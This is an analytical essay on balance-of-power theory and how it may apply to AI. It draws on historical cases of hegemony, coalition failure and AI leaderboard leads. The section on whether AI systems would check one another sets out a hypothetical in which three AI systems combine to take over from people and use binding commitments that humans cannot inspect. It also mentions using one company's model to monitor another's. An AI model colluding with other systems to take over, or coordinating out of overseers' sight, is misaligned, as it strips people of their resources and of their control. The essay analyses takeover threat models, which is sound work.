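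Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, looked elsewhere. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, present the project's eight case studies, two of which concern Rome. The table gives a rough outcome for each of the systems:

| System | What happened |
|---|---|
| Middle East, 900–600 BCE | Assyria came to dominate, until Babylonians and Medes destroyed it |
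| Greece and Persia, fifth century BCE | The main Greek city-states stayed independent |
| Mediterranean, around 200 BCE | Rome went on to conquer nearly all of it |
| India, 600–232 BCE | One kingdom, later under the Maurya dynasty, conquered most of the subcontinent |
| China, up to 221 BCE | The state of Qin conquered all its rivals |
| The Americas, 1400–1800 CE | The Aztecs and Incas dominated their regions until Spain conquered them |
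| East Asia, 1300–1900 CE | China remained the leading power for most of the period |

Kaufman and colleagues write that "the brute outcome over and over again is hegemony, not balance". Only the Greek resistance to Persia looks like a clear success of balancing, and it succeeded partly because the sea was an important obstacle to Persian expansion. A coalition eventually defeated Assyria, but only after Assyria had dominated the region for more than a century.

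The political scientist Daniel Nexon reviewed this book and three others in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009) and concluded that the evidence contradicts strong versions of the theory. The evidence may be consistent with a weaker version, in which states tend to balance against a leader but may fail to stop it. Europe may have been unusual partly because powers from its edges, such as Russia and the United States, kept joining the contest.

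These cases suggest that we shouldn't rely on rivals to prevent one party from getting far ahead. But they are weaker evidence for dominance in the full sense. Kaufman and colleagues count a system as hierarchical if one state controls most of it, and even Rome had a powerful neighbour in the Parthian Empire. Nearly all the winners also lost their position later. Oxford University Press (2019) gives China as an exception, saying that its heartland never returned to a struggle between several states after 221 BCE. That is too strong, because China split into three rival kingdoms in the third century CE and broke up several more times. Still, it was reunited each time, unlike the Roman Empire.

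### Why coalitions fail

Stopping a leader benefits every weaker state, including those that don't help. Suppose five states each expect to lose 100 if the leader wins, and the leader has an 80% chance of winning. Each state that joins a coalition gives up 30 and lowers that chance by 15 percentage points. If all five joined, each would give up 30 and reduce its expected loss by 75. But a state's own contribution reduces its expected loss by only 15, whatever the others do, so all five stay out unless they can reward members or punish those that refuse.

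A leader can make this worse by offering selected rivals a share of the gains. It can also bribe officials or support one faction against another, so that a state collapses from within.

States may also fail to recognise the threat in time. Several powers often want to dominate, and a coalition that defeats the old leader can make it easier for the next one to take over. A state may also reasonably fear a hostile neighbour more than a stronger power far away. Governments today might similarly overlook the danger from their own AI systems if each saw a rival's AI programme as the main threat and relied on its own systems for protection.

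Even a state that sees the danger may be unable to respond. Copying a rival's army or tax system usually harms some powerful people at home, who have good reason to resist.

A leader can overcome a large majority by defeating rivals one at a time. For example, a leader with 30% of a region's resources might face seven rivals with 10% each, who together hold more than twice as much. If the leader defeats three of them one by one and can use everything it captures, it has 60%. If it can use only half, it has 45%, which is still more than the remaining rivals' combined 40%.

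Much therefore depends on how useful captured resources are. Ancient empires had to station soldiers in conquered provinces and govern people who might revolt, and the empires with better administration grew larger. An AI that took over a data centre might be able to use nearly all the chips immediately. But it would still need electricity and repairs, and the owners could cut off both.

Some conditions help a coalition. Strong states near the leader have the most reason to resist it, while distant states tend to leave resistance to the nearby ones. An expanding empire also meets new opponents at its borders, who may copy its methods. Conquered people with a strong identity are harder to rule. Nationalism, for example, helped end the European colonial empires in the twentieth century.

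### Would AI systems check one another or combine?

If several AI systems had different goals, each would have a reason to stop the others from taking over. People could benefit from this, for instance by using one company's model to monitor another's. But the systems might do better by cooperating with each other, especially if people still held most of what the systems wanted.

Suppose three AI systems each control 10% of the world's resources and people control 70%. If the systems combined, they would have a 60% chance of taking everything, which they would split equally. Each would then expect 20%, twice what it has now. People could offer 25% to the first system that revealed the plan and still have plenty left. The offer might fail if the systems didn't believe it, or if they had found a way to bind themselves to one another.

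The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks powerful AIs might be able to make such binding commitments, for example by delegating a task to another system whose instructions everyone can inspect. This could matter in a prisoner's dilemma, where each of two parties does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, yet both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Two AIs could achieve mutual cooperation if each committed to cooperating if and only if the other had made the same commitment. People can't inspect one another's minds, so they might be left out of such agreements.

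Commitments can also make conflict worse. If two AIs each bind themselves to demanding 60% of something before learning what the other has done, neither can back down. Fighting between them would stop either from dominating easily, but it could be very dangerous for everyone else.

We have little evidence about which is more likely. GPT-5.6 Sol undercut its own minimum price in the simulated vending market, so AI cartels are not always stable. However, the models there had no way to make binding agreements.

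### How long do leads in AI last?

Leads among published AI models have been short. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for about a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the next longest lead, at a little over three months, according to an Epoch AI analysis published in July in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place had changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in early 2024, and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

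The seven weeks refer to how long a single model stays in first place. Companies may lead for longer, because a company that replaces its own best model ends one stay and begins another. According to ProPakistani, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead with a score of 161, one point above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, after Anthropic had been out of first place since 2024. So a developer can return to the top after a long time behind. But the scores are uncertain, so a one-point lead doesn't mean much.

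A seven-week lead leaves very little time to outgrow the world. In the earlier example based on Davidson's work, a company with a nine-month lead had to double its capital every month. With a seven-week lead, it would have to do so about every five days.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also limit a leader's advantage. In late 2025, Epoch estimated that they were about three months behind the best models on average. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't withdraw them, so weaker parties keep that level of capability even if the leader later stops sharing. Weaker parties still need enough chips to run the model, and a leader with far more chips can run more copies for longer.

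Knowledge also spreads when researchers change employers or publish their methods, and when developers train a model on the answers of a better one. Spies may also steal a model's weights. A developer can protect its lead by keeping its methods secret, securing scarce chips, or using its best model internally without releasing it. The index can't show a lead that comes from an unreleased model, because it covers only models that Epoch can test. If AI begins to speed up AI research greatly, the most important leads may therefore be the hardest for outsiders to see.

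### Rivalry and the people outside it

Close competition makes it harder for one developer to dominate the others, but it also adds to the pressure Hendrycks describes to neglect safety. A two-month delay to test a new model for safety would be longer than the typical stay at the top of Epoch's index. Competing developers may also use similar training methods and make the same mistakes. Their models could then be closely matched in capability and all have goals that people don't want.

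Rivals can also stay evenly matched while everyone else loses a great deal. For centuries, European states kept any one of them from controlling Europe while they conquered much of Asia, Africa and the Americas. AI companies, or their systems, could similarly keep pace with one another while each took over work, property and decisions that had belonged to other people.

Rivals may even have a reason to divide a weaker party's possessions among themselves. Kaufman and colleagues explain that great powers can preserve a balance by compensating each other, so that if one gains territory, the others gain some too. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided up Poland between 1772 and 1795, partly to keep any of them from gaining too much on the others. All three survived as great powers, and Poland had no independent state again until 1918.
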